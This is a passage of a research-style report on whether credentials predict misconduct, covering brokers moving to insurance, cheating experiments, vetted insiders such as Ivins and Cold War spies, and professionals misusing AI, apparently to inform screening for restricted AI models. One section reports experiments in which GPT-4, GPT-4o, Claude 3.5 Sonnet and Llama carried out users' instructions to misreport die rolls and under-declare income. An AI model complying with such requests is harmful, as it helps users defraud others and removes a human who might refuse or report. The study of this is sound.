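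The gap in departures between high-risk brokers and their colleagues had been steady until 2018, and it widened immediately afterwards. In 2019 high-risk brokers with an insurance licence were about 7.5 percentage points more likely to drop their FINRA registration than colleagues who also had an insurance licence. Over the whole period after 2018 the average increase was about two points a year, with a margin of error from close to zero to more than four. High-risk brokers without an insurance licence were no more likely to leave than before. According to the study, 98 percent of the high-risk brokers who left FINRA after 2018 were still registered to sell insurance in 2022. More than 90 percent of those in insurance could sell annuities, and over 75 percent had a state licence for variable annuities, whose value depends on underlying investments.

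The 98 percent figure is probably too high. Much of the study's sample consists of people who still held some registration in 2022, so someone who left FINRA to run a restaurant would be missing from it. The study puts the ordinary chance of leaving FINRA in a year below 1 percent, but about 450,000 of the 1.18 million people on BrokerCheck left over ten years, which is several percent a year. Only about 27 percent of those who left kept any other registration. The study also reports that none of the high-risk brokers left finance, which would be remarkable. A safer reading is that nearly all the targeted brokers who left FINRA but stayed in finance were in insurance.

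If some high-risk brokers left finance altogether, the rules did what FINRA presumably hoped, but the study would not have detected it. This could be why brokers without an insurance licence seemed not to react to the rules.

The estimates also don't support the study's statement that the proposals caused "thousands" of high-risk brokers to leave. Applying the 7.5-point increase of 2019 to all 4,062 gives about 300 people, and the increase applied only to those with insurance licences. The total over three years is more likely to be in the hundreds. That is still evidence of displacement among the brokers FINRA considered most dangerous.

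Most of these brokers were already in the insurance business and licensed for it, so they only gave up their brokerage licence, and FINRA stopped watching them. This kind of control mostly displaces people who already have an alternative, as someone refused a restricted AI model may have in an open one. Brokers were also more likely to switch in states where the insurance regulator had a smaller budget or imposed fewer fines per agent, and where insurance paid nearly as well as brokerage.

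The study provides less evidence about harm. Some of the displacement could have been good for customers if brokers who had recommended risky shares moved to selling car insurance. But fewer than 15 percent of the former brokers in insurance had licences for products such as home or car cover. In a random check of 100 former brokers' online profiles, at least 60 were selling insurance products, and the rest were mostly unclear. The variable annuity licences are weaker evidence than they appear, because the SEC also requires a securities licence. A former broker without one can't lawfully sell variable annuities, though he can sell fixed annuities and those whose return follows a share index.

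Usable data on misconduct after the switch came only from Texas. Agents there with a record of misconduct, in insurance or brokerage, were more than twelve times as likely as the average agent to commit more. The average rate was 0.086 percent a year, so even agents with a record had little more than a 1 percent chance of misconduct in a given year. Former brokers with clean histories had slightly lower rates of misconduct than other agents. But the Texas figures cover all agents with a record, not just the brokers whom FINRA's proposals pushed out, and they don't compare the same person's conduct before and after leaving.

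Customers could therefore have ended up better or worse off overall. The displaced brokers may have done as much damage under a weaker regulator, or less because they had fewer products to sell. Brokerage customers may have benefited from their departure. To measure the overall effect, a researcher would need complaints against the same people under both regulators, across many states. When Honigsberg and colleagues asked state insurance regulators for records of misconduct, most declined, often saying that the information was confidential or that they didn't track it.

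## Experiments on status, professional role and cheating

Experiments can separate the effect of a situation from the kind of person in it, which court records and professional registers can't do. Researchers offer people money for a lie that nobody can catch, and randomly assign them to different versions of the situation. Because assignment is random, the situation is the likely cause of any difference in behavior between the groups.

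### Measuring lies that nobody sees

In the simplest version, a participant tosses a coin in private and reports the result, knowing that only heads pays. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but researchers can compare the group's reports with what chance would produce. Suppose 100 people toss a coin and 65 report heads. Only about 50 should have got heads, so about 15 of the 50 who got tails lied, or about 30 percent.

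In die-roll experiments, participants usually earn more for reporting a higher number. Researchers count the reported ones, since nobody gains by falsely reporting a one. Honest participants would report a one about 17 percent of the time. If only 8 percent of reports are ones, about half of the participants who rolled a one reported a higher number.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies and found that participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, even when the payoff was 500 times larger. If participants had cared only about money, they would all have claimed the top prize.

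Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, cite studies in which lying in the die task predicted fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling.

### Who lies, and when

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) pooled 558 experiments in which 44,050 participants had a chance to lie. About 30 percent lied when reporting coin flips and 52 percent when reporting die rolls. About half lied when doing so meant misleading another player, or when they reported how many puzzles they had solved.

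Personal characteristics made little difference. Forty-two percent of men lied, compared with 38 percent of women. Each extra year of age lowered the chance of lying by 0.28 percentage points, so a 60-year-old was about 11 points less likely to lie than a 20-year-old. Economics students were no more dishonest than other students, and in most tasks students behaved much like non-students.

The age result is the opposite of the pattern in the physicians' records, where older doctors were more likely to be excluded for fraud. Opportunity could explain the difference, since everyone in a coin-flip experiment has the same chance to cheat.

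Circumstances mattered somewhat more. After adjusting for other differences, the share of liars was 15 percentage points lower in experiments outside the laboratory. A reminder about ethics reduced lying by roughly 16 points, though mostly in games where one player can mislead another. In those games, people also lied a little less when the victim stood to lose more.

The averages are less reliable than they appear. Gerlach and colleagues found signs that researchers had published striking results more readily than dull ones, and 77 percent of the experiments they analyzed used students. *Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023), a post on the Data Colada blog, showed that some estimates depended on very few people. In one experiment with 60 participants, about four would have reported the lowest score if everyone had been honest. None did, so the analysis recorded that all 60 had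 lied. The analysis also counted a single paper that offered people a chocolate for lying as 48 separate experiments. After correcting errors that the critics had found, Gerlach and colleagues still got a gap of 20 points between dice and coin experiments, down from 22. But both sides agree that the gap may come from differences in prizes and participants.

People also cheat in groups. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, an analysis of group experiments with 10,923 participants, found that group members' behaviour was correlated when they played repeatedly. This is what Dimmock and colleagues' study of merged advisory firms would suggest.

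### Social class

*Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) reports seven studies, all of which support the claim in its title. In two of them, roadside observers rated passing cars by make, age and appearance. Drivers of higher-rated cars were more likely to cut in front of other cars at a junction and to drive past a pedestrian waiting at a crossing.

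In another study, a computer showed each person five die rolls that always added up to 12, so the researchers knew who exaggerated their total. Participants also placed themselves on a ladder of social rank, and each higher rung was associated with a claim about 0.22 points larger. On a ten-rung ladder, people at the top would exaggerate by about two points more than those at the bottom, out of a possible 18.

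Only one of the seven studies assigned rank at random. The researchers made about 130 people feel higher or lower in rank by asking them to compare themselves with those at the very bottom or the very top of society. They then offered everyone sweets from a jar that was supposedly for children. People who felt higher took 1.17 sweets on average, and people who felt lower took 0.60. This design can show cause, but the feeling of superiority lasted only a few minutes and the difference in behaviour was about half a sweet.

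The seven results are also suspiciously consistent. Five of them only just reached statistical significance. If the true effects were about as large as those estimates, each of the five studies would have had about a 50% chance of reaching significance, and all five would do so only about once in 32 attempts. Piff and colleagues may have been lucky, or less favorable results may have gone unreported.

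A later study narrows the claim. Gustafson quotes the finding of David Dubois, Derek Rucker and Adam Galinsky, in *Social Class, Power, and Selfishness*, that people of higher class were more likely to cheat for themselves, while people of lower class were more likely to cheat to help someone else. If so, class would affect the type of offence more than the willingness to offend.

Even if its findings are right, this research offers little help in deciding how to treat credentials. The ladder combines money, education and job, so a poorly paid security researcher and a rich heir with no qualifications might choose the same rung.

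### Bankers reminded of their jobs

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tested a professional role more directly. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank, who had worked in banking for 11.5 years on average. Half answered seven questions about their jobs, such as which bank employed them, and the rest answered questions such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times, with about $20 at stake on each toss. To imitate the competition in banking, the researchers paid only those who did at least as well as a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial.

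Bankers who had answered the television questions reported wins on 51.6 percent of tosses, close to the 50 percent expected from honest reporting. Those who had answered questions about their jobs reported 58.2 percent, which means they reported about one losing toss in six as a win. Questions about their jobs didn't make 133 employees in other industries less honest. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the culture of banking weakens people's honesty.

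The 6.6-percentage-point increase is an imprecise estimate, since the published averages and spreads imply a range from almost zero to about 13 points. The University of Zurich, where the researchers worked, also cautioned that the study didn't show that bankers are generally dishonest or that the whole industry has a bad culture.

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 768 bankers in Asia Pacific and the Middle East, and with 514 people in other jobs. The table gives the share of tosses each group reported as wins. The figures for Cohn and colleagues' non-bankers come from Collins (2022), *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*.

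| Group | People | Not reminded of job | Reminded of job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers, Cohn and colleagues | 128 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| Other employees, Cohn and colleagues | 133 | 59.8% | 55.8% |
| Bankers, Asia Pacific | 620 | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| Bankers, Middle East | 148 | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Other employees, Asia Pacific | 242 | 54.8% | 58.5% |
| Financial regulators, Middle East | 67 | 51.1% | 50.3% |
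| Financial regulators, Europe | 205 | 52.6% | 52.2% |

Rahwan and colleagues found no statistically significant changes, and the largest change they measured was among people who weren't bankers. The sample of bankers in Asia Pacific was big enough to rule out an effect of 6.6 points, since its margin of error runs from about two points below zero to four above. The Middle Eastern sample was too small to rule out an effect of that size.

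Part of the disagreement may come from which banks took part. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, Rahwan's team approached 27 institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed. Many of the others feared what the study might find. Rahwan and colleagues therefore suspect that only banks with a sound culture agreed to take part. Cohn and colleagues made a similar objection, and added that the bank they had studied did more trading and investment business. An AI provider that asks employers to vouch for staff could face the same problem, because the firms most willing to be checked may be the ones that least need it.

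Collins thinks the original result is noise. He points out that the bankers who hadn't thought about work were the most honest group in the study, so the same data could support a headline about how honest bankers are. He also mentions an experiment by Huber and others in which financial professionals behaved more honestly in a financial setting. These studies give no good reason to treat a banker as a higher or lower risk than someone in another profession.

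These experiments also provide little evidence about how years in a bad workplace affect people, because answering seven questions about a bank is very different from working in one. The merger study of financial advisers is better evidence that a workplace can change behaviour.

### From a coin toss to a fraud

The participants in these experiments risked almost nothing. The most a banker could gain was about $200, a tiny sum beside the losses in ACFE's cases. In Abeler and colleagues' data, a payoff 500 times larger didn't change behaviour, which is some reassurance that the findings hold at higher stakes, but the payoffs started at a few cents, so even the larger ones were small.

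Participants in the experiments did not risk their careers by cheating. A doctor who bills for imaginary patients can lose her licence, income and standing, and fear of this may keep many doctors honest who would lie about a coin toss. If so, the experiments don't test one of the best arguments for trusting people with credentials, that they have more to lose.

Misreporting a coin toss also takes only seconds, whereas an embezzler may have to keep the records consistent for a year or more, fend off questions and decide each month to continue. No coin task reproduces this long deception, or the secret debt that Cressey thought came before it.

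Between 30 and 52 percent of people lied in the standard tasks, but only 0.6 percent of American financial advisers got a new misconduct entry in a given year. Even allowing for unreported misconduct, most people who would lie about a die roll probably never commit a recorded offence. A provider that screened applicants with such a game would reject a third to a half of them, and the version in which people roll in private can't identify individual liars anyway.

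### Letting a machine do the lying

People seem to lie more readily when they deal with a machine. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment in which participants cheated about three times as much with a machine as with a person. If that holds elsewhere, an applicant who uploads documents to a website may be more tempted to lie than one who talks to an interviewer.

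People can also use AI advice as an excuse to cheat. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants read AI-written advice before reporting a die roll. Advice to cheat raised the average report from 4.22 to 4.99, while advice to be honest had no effect.

Köbis and colleagues let people hand the reporting to a machine. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, so honest reports paid 35 cents and the maximum was 60. In one study of 597 people, the researchers randomly assigned how each person would report. In another study of 801 people, participants with access to a machine could choose whether to use it, and about half did. The two studies had nearly the same results.

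| How the rolls were reported | What the participant did | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Typed in each number | 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

More people asked for a lie when they could do so less explicitly. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to the moral discomfort of requesting a lie outright. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has plainly ordered a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. Cressey's embezzlers needed a phrase such as "only borrowing" to justify the theft to themselves, and a vague instruction may serve the same purpose.

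The 15 percent figure probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so anyone who moved it off the end out of habit, or without thinking about lying, counted as a cheat. The drop from 95 to 75 percent is harder to dismiss, because the people who wrote rules had to specify each false report.

The difference is still far larger than any Gerlach and colleagues found between men and women or between young and old. It came from changing the form of the instructions given to participants from the same pool, so it is the clearest evidence in this section that a situation can matter more than the kind of person in it.

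In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary English for both a human agent and an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for AI. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 79 percent. About half of the human agents refused, although they stood to earn more by obeying.

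A final study used a tax task instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income, and 35 percent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Models complied with about 60 percent of the requests to declare nothing, compared with 25 to 40 percent for people across the two tasks. Here participants did ask machines for slightly more cheating, telling them to declare 82.9 percent of income on average, compared with 85.0 percent for human agents.

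Köbis and colleagues also tested warnings. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness had little effect on three of the four models in the die task. The most effective warning was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's message. Such bans are hard to use widely because a provider would have to write a separate one for every kind of fraud. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to the models people use now. The findings about how people give instructions should stay relevant for longer.

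Two papers discuss the subject without new experiments of this kind. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that dishonesty will increase as people delegate more, because AI systems tend to please their users. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a different process, in which people's morals stay fixed but AI agents change which kinds of behaviour are advantageous, and so which become common.

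If the accountant with the nonexistent supplier asked a junior colleague to enter the false invoice, he might refuse or report her. An obedient model would do neither, so by using one she avoids involving a possible witness, although Köbis and colleagues note that the model may leave more evidence behind.

How the security researcher instructs a restricted model may matter more than her credentials. If she can tell an agent to "find a way in" and leave the rest to it, she never has to explicitly order a break-in. A provider could require her to name the network and state who authorised the test before the agent starts. She could still lie, but she would have to do it outright, and far fewer people were willing to do that in Köbis's experiments.

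## Vetted insiders in laboratories and secret services

Fraudsters mostly want money. The AI misuse that governments fear most, such as help with a biological weapon, could kill many people without making the culprit any money, so research on fraud may be a poor guide to it. The closest alternative is the record of people whom governments vetted and then trusted with pathogens, secrets or nuclear weapons.

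### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to two American senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax at the U.S. Army's biodefence institute since 1980.

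Investigators first suspected a different insider, Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same institute. They cleared him after genetic tests pointed to a batch of spores that Ivins had made and kept, and that Hatfill had never had access to. They then ruled out everyone else with access to the batch. Door records showed that Ivins had spent about 9 hours in his laboratory outside normal hours between January and July 2001, and about 31 hours in September alone. He couldn't explain the September hours. Investigators thought he wanted to rescue his life's work, which seemed about to fail. He died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

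The FBI had overstated part of its case. A National Research Council committee of scientists examined the laboratory work in *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), and the announcement of its findings was titled *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*. The Associated Press (2011) quoted the committee's view that the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated". The committee didn't review Ivins's behaviour or the ordinary forensic evidence, and it didn't contradict the FBI's conclusion. Ivins is therefore the probable sender, and any lesson about vetting drawn from his case is no more certain than his guilt.

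According to Lawfare, a second panel, which a federal judge had ordered to study Ivins's mental health, concluded in 2011 that decades of mental problems should have kept him from getting a security clearance or working with dangerous pathogens. The Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* adds that he had sought psychiatric treatment in 1978, two years before he joined the institute. The psychiatrist who treated him then hadn't seen him for two decades, but wondered at once whether he had sent the letters.

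The people who vetted Ivins had some of this information. According to a talk by panel member Ron Schouten, reported in NTI's *Risky Business*, Ivins had put question marks beside the questions about depression and multiple personality disorder on his clearance forms, and nobody asked him what he meant. His therapists had sent letters that should have raised concern, but officials never read them because of their "length and illegibility".

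Accounts differ on when the Army cleared him. The Bulletin says he needed a "secret" clearance to start work in 1980, while an Army spokeswoman told CBS News that he got one in September 2004 and that periodic reinvestigations weren't required until 2009. These may be different clearances. If the Army's date is right, the Army cleared him three years after the letters, in the year The Bulletin says investigators began to suspect him.

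This evidence counts more against careless vetting than against vetting itself. Security at Ivins's workplace was generally loose. PBS's *Secret Reports* describes an Army audit of three laboratories on the same base. Two didn't know about the regulation on hazardous biological substances, and the third ignored it as outdated.

The panel also had advantages over any employer, since it knew how the case had ended and had psychiatric records that a court had unsealed. Many people spend years in psychiatric treatment and never hurt anyone, and the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes that none of the panel's members believed in a "bioterrorist profile".

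### Spies who passed the checks

Ana Montes became the top official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, and spied for Cuba for 17 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes how a fellow graduate student recruited her in the mid-1980s. In March 1985 the two women travelled to Cuba on false passports for training, which included practice at passing lie detector tests. Montes built her career in intelligence only after this training. Her employer could have checked her identity, degree and job history and found them all genuine.

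Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI analyst who sold secrets to Moscow, used his knowledge of the bureau's checks to reduce his risk of being caught. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that he searched the FBI's internal database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. He changed how he contacted the Russians whenever he felt the FBI was getting close, and he avoided jobs that would have required a lie detector test. Staff of an AI company who know how it monitors accounts would have a similar advantage.

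A Justice Department report attributed Hanssen's spying to low self-esteem, a wish to prove himself cleverer than others, a lifelong fascination with espionage, money, and confidence that he would get away with it. Most of these traits and motives would never appear in a database.

Cressey studied only people who had taken a position of trust in good faith, so he left out offenders like Montes. Checking someone's role does not stop a person like her, who is patient enough to get the role first. Kendall Myers, another spy for Cuba, did the same. His handlers told him to find a job in Washington with access to secrets, and the State Department later gave him a "secret" and then a "top secret" clearance. He and his wife spied for 30 years.

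Checks that rely on the employee's honesty are weak too. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor in Hawaii, had to declare his contacts with foreigners. He was having an affair with a Chinese graduate student and passing her secrets, so he declared her under a masculine version of her name.

### How many spies already had a clearance

Herbig works at a Pentagon research centre that keeps a database of 209 Americans who spied or tried to. Most of them already held a security clearance when they began.

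| Began spying | People | Had a clearance | Had none | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51 (75%) | 12 | 5 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 50 (68%) | 21 | 3 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37 (55%) | 29 | 1 |
| All | 209 | 138 (66%) | 62 | 9 |

Many of the 62 people without a clearance depended on someone who had passed the checks. Twenty-one had an accomplice with access to secrets, and one relied on an accomplice's memory. Ten more passed on what they remembered from earlier access, and two had kept documents after losing access. Adding these 34 to the 138 gives 172 people, or 82 percent of the total.

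The falling share of cleared spies partly reflects what the database counts. In recent decades the authorities have increasingly treated leaks, illegal exports and the theft of trade secrets as espionage, and people can commit some of those offences without a clearance.

Cleared people make up most of the spies because other people rarely get the chance, just as bank staff make up most of the bank embezzlers. Espionage of this kind is position-limited, and the clearance is part of the position, so their share of the cases doesn't mean that cleared people are especially disloyal.

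The case for vetting rests on how few cleared people are known to have offended. About 3.2 million Americans held clearances in 1993 and 2.4 million in 2009, according to the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009). The 37 cleared people known to have begun spying between 1990 and 2015 amount to roughly one a year for every two million clearance holders. Even if nine out of ten spies were never found, the rate would be about one in 200,000 a year. By contrast, about one American financial adviser in 170 gets a new misconduct entry each year, though an entry can be for a settled complaint, which is much less serious than spying.

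It is harder to say how much of this is due to vetting. Most people would never sell secrets, vetted or not, and there is no group of unvetted people with the same access to compare with vetted staff. Nobody counts the would-be spies who didn't apply because they expected to fail vetting. Late discovery also makes the recent figures look better than they are. Someone who began spying in 2005 and lasted as long as Montes would have been discovered in 2022, seven years after the database ends.

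Small numbers make other findings unstable as well. The National Research Council quoted an earlier edition of Herbig's study, which found that only one of the Americans who had begun spying since 1990, or 7 percent, did so solely for money, compared with 74 percent of those who began in the 1980s. In the 2017 edition, which had more cases and counted motives somewhat differently, money was again the most common motive among recent spies, at 28 percent, followed by divided loyalties at 22 percent. These figures are therefore weak grounds for concluding that fraud and espionage have entirely different causes.

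The same is true of insider crime at guarded sites. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019), an essay on the people and systems that control nuclear weapons, cites a 1990 study of 62 insider crimes in other industries, which was done to help protect nuclear sites. Even among insiders who acted alone, 68 percent did it for money. Most of the rest acted out of emotional disturbance, including anger at their employer. However, the study used these cases as stand-ins for nuclear crime, and people who steal for money may be quite unlike someone who wants to cause mass death.

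### What the checks look for

The American government screens people who work with dangerous pathogens through a check called the security risk assessment. The National Research Council reported in 2009 that the FBI searched databases for a fixed list of disqualifying facts, including a conviction or pending charge for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, illegal drug use, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, commitment to a mental institution, and suspected involvement with terrorists or a foreign power. Approval lasted five years, during which the FBI monitored some databases and received automatic notice of some arrests. The assessment did not include a drug test or a review of the applicant's finances.

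The government refused 192 of 31,349 applications, or 0.6 percent, and reversed 22 of those refusals on appeal. The committee pointed out that the low refusal rate could mean the check was too lax, or that laboratories had weeded out unsuitable people before they applied. Nobody can tell which without knowing how many dangerous people applied. Nor can anyone know whether any of the people refused would have done harm.

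Ivins would probably have passed the check. It disqualified people who had been committed to an institution, but not those who sought psychiatric treatment voluntarily, as he did in 1978. According to The Bulletin, he was not hospitalised involuntarily until July 2008, weeks before his death. A stricter rule might have caught him, but it would also have excluded many harmless scientists and given others a reason to avoid treatment.

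The committee looked for better tests and found no "silver bullet". Lie detectors raise too many false alarms when offenders are very rare. In one worked example, a test sensitive enough to catch eight of ten spies among 10,000 employees would also flag about 1,600 loyal ones. Honesty questionnaires can predict theft and absenteeism, but no research had linked their results to espionage or sabotage. Personality tests screen for mental illness, which studies have found is no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population.

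Screening can make things worse if managers trust it too much. The committee cites a warning from a society of occupational psychologists that theft might rise if an employer starts testing applicants for honesty and then drops its other safeguards, such as cameras. An AI provider would run the same risk if it verified users and then monitored their accounts less closely.

The committee recommended keeping the security risk assessment, letting people who failed it explain their circumstances, and relying more on managers and colleagues to notice trouble. In *Lessons not learned*, Culp argues that this kind of approach is too lenient and that microbiologists should face the same scrutiny as scientists who work with nuclear weapons. The committee's worry about losing good researchers is reasonable, but Culp has a point that a pathogen can be as dangerous as a weapon.

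The scrutiny he has in mind resembles a personnel reliability programme, which is meant to ensure that people who handle nuclear weapons or similarly dangerous materials are fit to do so. In the American military version, before certifying someone, commanders consider a security investigation and the person's medical and personnel records. Supervisors and colleagues then watch for changes, and the checks are repeated periodically. This process covers far more than the security risk assessment.

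The certification programme still misses people. Schouten describes a 1991 study of a submarine base in Washington State that held 1,700 nuclear weapons. About 1,000 of its 5,000 service members were certified. In one year, one of these certified people died by suicide, another killed someone and then himself, and two more committed murder. These cases were chosen to show failures, so they don't show how many dangerous people the programme removed.

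Schouten thinks repeated checks and continuous monitoring matter more than the check at entry, because insiders seem to form their intentions more often after they are hired than before. Herbig's earlier edition offers some support, since in a third of its cases an event in the person's life during the previous six to eight months, good or bad, had triggered the spying. This also fits Cressey's view that the problem behind an offence arises after someone has earned trust.

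### Warning signs

CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has the largest collection of insider cases. Its *Insider Threat Database Structure* reports that CERT has gathered more than 700 cases of sabotage, fraud, theft of intellectual property and espionage since 2001, and that an American court found the insider guilty in every case.

Bunn and Sagan report that, in a set of computer system sabotage cases studied by Carnegie Mellon researchers, supervisors or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour by 97 percent of the saboteurs before the attack. In 92 percent of cases, the attack followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute.

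These figures suggest that employers should shut off a person's access promptly when they dismiss him. They are much weaker evidence about whom to suspect, because the files, like ACFE's on fraud, include no honest colleagues for comparison. Bunn and Sagan's guide has a similar limit. It collects failures by design, so it can show how vetting goes wrong but not how often. In the transcript *Insider Threats Panel* (2017), one of them explains that they wrote it because guides to best practice in nuclear security rarely described the mistakes behind their advice.

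Events that seemed unrelated at the time can also look connected in hindsight. A Department of Defense review examined the case of Aaron Alexis, a contractor with a clearance who carried out a mass shooting at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. The events in his past gave little warning individually, but together they formed a pattern that would have prompted an investigation. No single official had seen them all.

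Even so, the failure to act on some warnings is hard to excuse. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. For years he had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and supervisors. Bunn and Sagan explain that removing him would have been slow and troublesome, that the Army was short of psychiatrists, and that some officers feared being accused of discriminating against a Muslim. He was also due to move to another base, where he would be someone else's responsibility.

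All of his official evaluations were positive. The Army kept more detailed files only at each base and destroyed them when an officer moved. So when an FBI-led team examined his emails to a known terrorist, it read the evaluations, spoke to none of his colleagues, and decided that he was doing research. An AI provider that asks for an employer's letter relies on a similar document, and an employer who wants someone to leave has a reason to write a favorable one.

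## Professionals caught misusing AI

Spies such as Montes and Hanssen did their damage without AI. Since 2025, prosecutors, employers and AI companies have described people who used AI while abusing their positions. Such cases are still few, and in most of them the offender used AI for something they could have done without it.

### Cases from the workplace

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers from Virginia, worked for a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and stored data for some of them. The company fired both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, they deleted about 96 government databases over the next several hours.

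The Justice Department's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases* summarises the indictment, which alleges that Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear system logs about a minute after deleting a Homeland Security database. CyberScoop reports that he allegedly also asked how to clear a Windows server's logs. A jury convicted Sohaib in May 2026, but the alleged questions to the AI tool were Muneeb's.

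If the allegation is true, AI still made little difference, because the database was already gone and technical manuals explain how to clear logs. The brothers did need working logins, and theirs evidently still worked after their jobs ended. An AI provider could hardly have distinguished Muneeb's question from a system administrator's routine one.

Unusually, a criminal record check would have helped. Both brothers had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access government computers without authorisation. Their employer fired them when it discovered Sohaib's conviction, but by then they already had the access they used for revenge.

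A partner at the accounting firm KPMG Australia used AI to cheat in an exam about AI. International Accounting Bulletin reports that the partner, a registered company auditor, took the firm's AI training in July 2025 and uploaded the reference manual to an AI tool to answer a question, which KPMG's rules forbade. The firm's monitoring detected this in August, and KPMG docked the partner more than A$10,000 of future income. HCAMag's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach* reports a total of 28 cases of AI-related misconduct at the firm in that financial year.

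Looking up an exam answer is a small offence, but passing exams is much of what a credential is supposed to prove. Someone who passed at home by using a chatbot holds the same certificate as someone who studied. According to The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026), the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, the world's largest accounting body, ended remote exams in late 2025 because its safeguards couldn't keep up with cheating.

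The partner's offence might never have appeared on a register either. Australian audit firms have no duty to report such misconduct, and partners are expected to report themselves to their professional body. The corporate regulator said it would take no further action until that body started disciplinary proceedings.

Fake expense receipts are far more common. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* reports that AppZen, which sells software that checks expense claims, found 1,471 AI-made receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies. They were worth $148,143 in all, or about $100 a receipt and $200 a person. AppZen's technology chief, quoted in Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, thinks employees choose small sums to stay under the limit for automatic approval. One person filed 45 fakes averaging just under $50.

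A thief can steal much more with a senior post than with an image generator. In May 2026, Jordan Khammar, a financial director, pleaded guilty to a scheme that took over $7.9 million from his employer in a decade (IRS, 2026). His case involved no mention of AI, and he stole more than 50 times as much as AppZen's 745 employees combined.

Some investment fraud cases mention AI only because the company claimed to sell it, and the alleged fraud did not depend on getting AI to produce anything. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes the indictment of two executives of iLearning, an AI company, who allegedly used fake customer contracts to invent more than 90 percent of its annual revenue. The Justice Department charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with raising money by claiming that AI completed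 customers' purchases when teams of people did much of the work.

Prosecutions for AI-forged medical records or AI-aided insider trading are harder to find. Their scarcity is only weak evidence that nobody does these things, because a prosecutor has to prove that a bill was false but not which software wrote it.

### Mistakes and misuse

Many of the professionals who have gotten into trouble over AI were careless. *Lawyer Files ChatGPT's False Claims in Murder Appeal* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports on a New Mexico lawyer who put false claims generated by ChatGPT into a court filing. He was held in contempt, sanctioned $5,000 and subjected to disciplinary proceedings.

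Most lawyers sanctioned for citing invented cases probably trusted the chatbot and didn't check. Inventing a case would be a foolish way to deceive a court, since the judge and the other side can look it up in minutes and the lawyer's name is on the filing. An accountant who submits an invoice from a nonexistent supplier knows that it is false and hopes to be paid because of it.

Carelessness can turn into deception, as when a lawyer learns that a cited case is invented and keeps defending it. Others may avoid checking because they suspect they would find errors, much as participants in Köbis's experiments could give a machine a vague goal and let it produce the lies.

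Careless people leave clearer records of misuse than dishonest ones, which is a problem for screening. A provider that rejected anyone with an AI-related sanction would turn away the New Mexico lawyer and might well admit the KPMG partner. The provider would still have some reason to worry about the lawyer, because a careless user of a restricted model could test the wrong network or leave the account open on a shared computer. Training and account limits are the right response to that risk, but they would do little to stop someone who means harm.

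### How common is it?

In May 2026, Atomik Research surveyed 1,000 American and 1,000 British workers for Emburse, a company that sells expense software. Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense* (2026) reports that 40 percent of the Americans had used AI to make a fake receipt. Nineteen percent had invented a purchase, 15 percent had inflated a real one, and 6 percent had replaced a lost receipt for a real purchase. Emburse's *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (2026) gives 34 percent for the two countries together, which implies about 28 percent in Britain.

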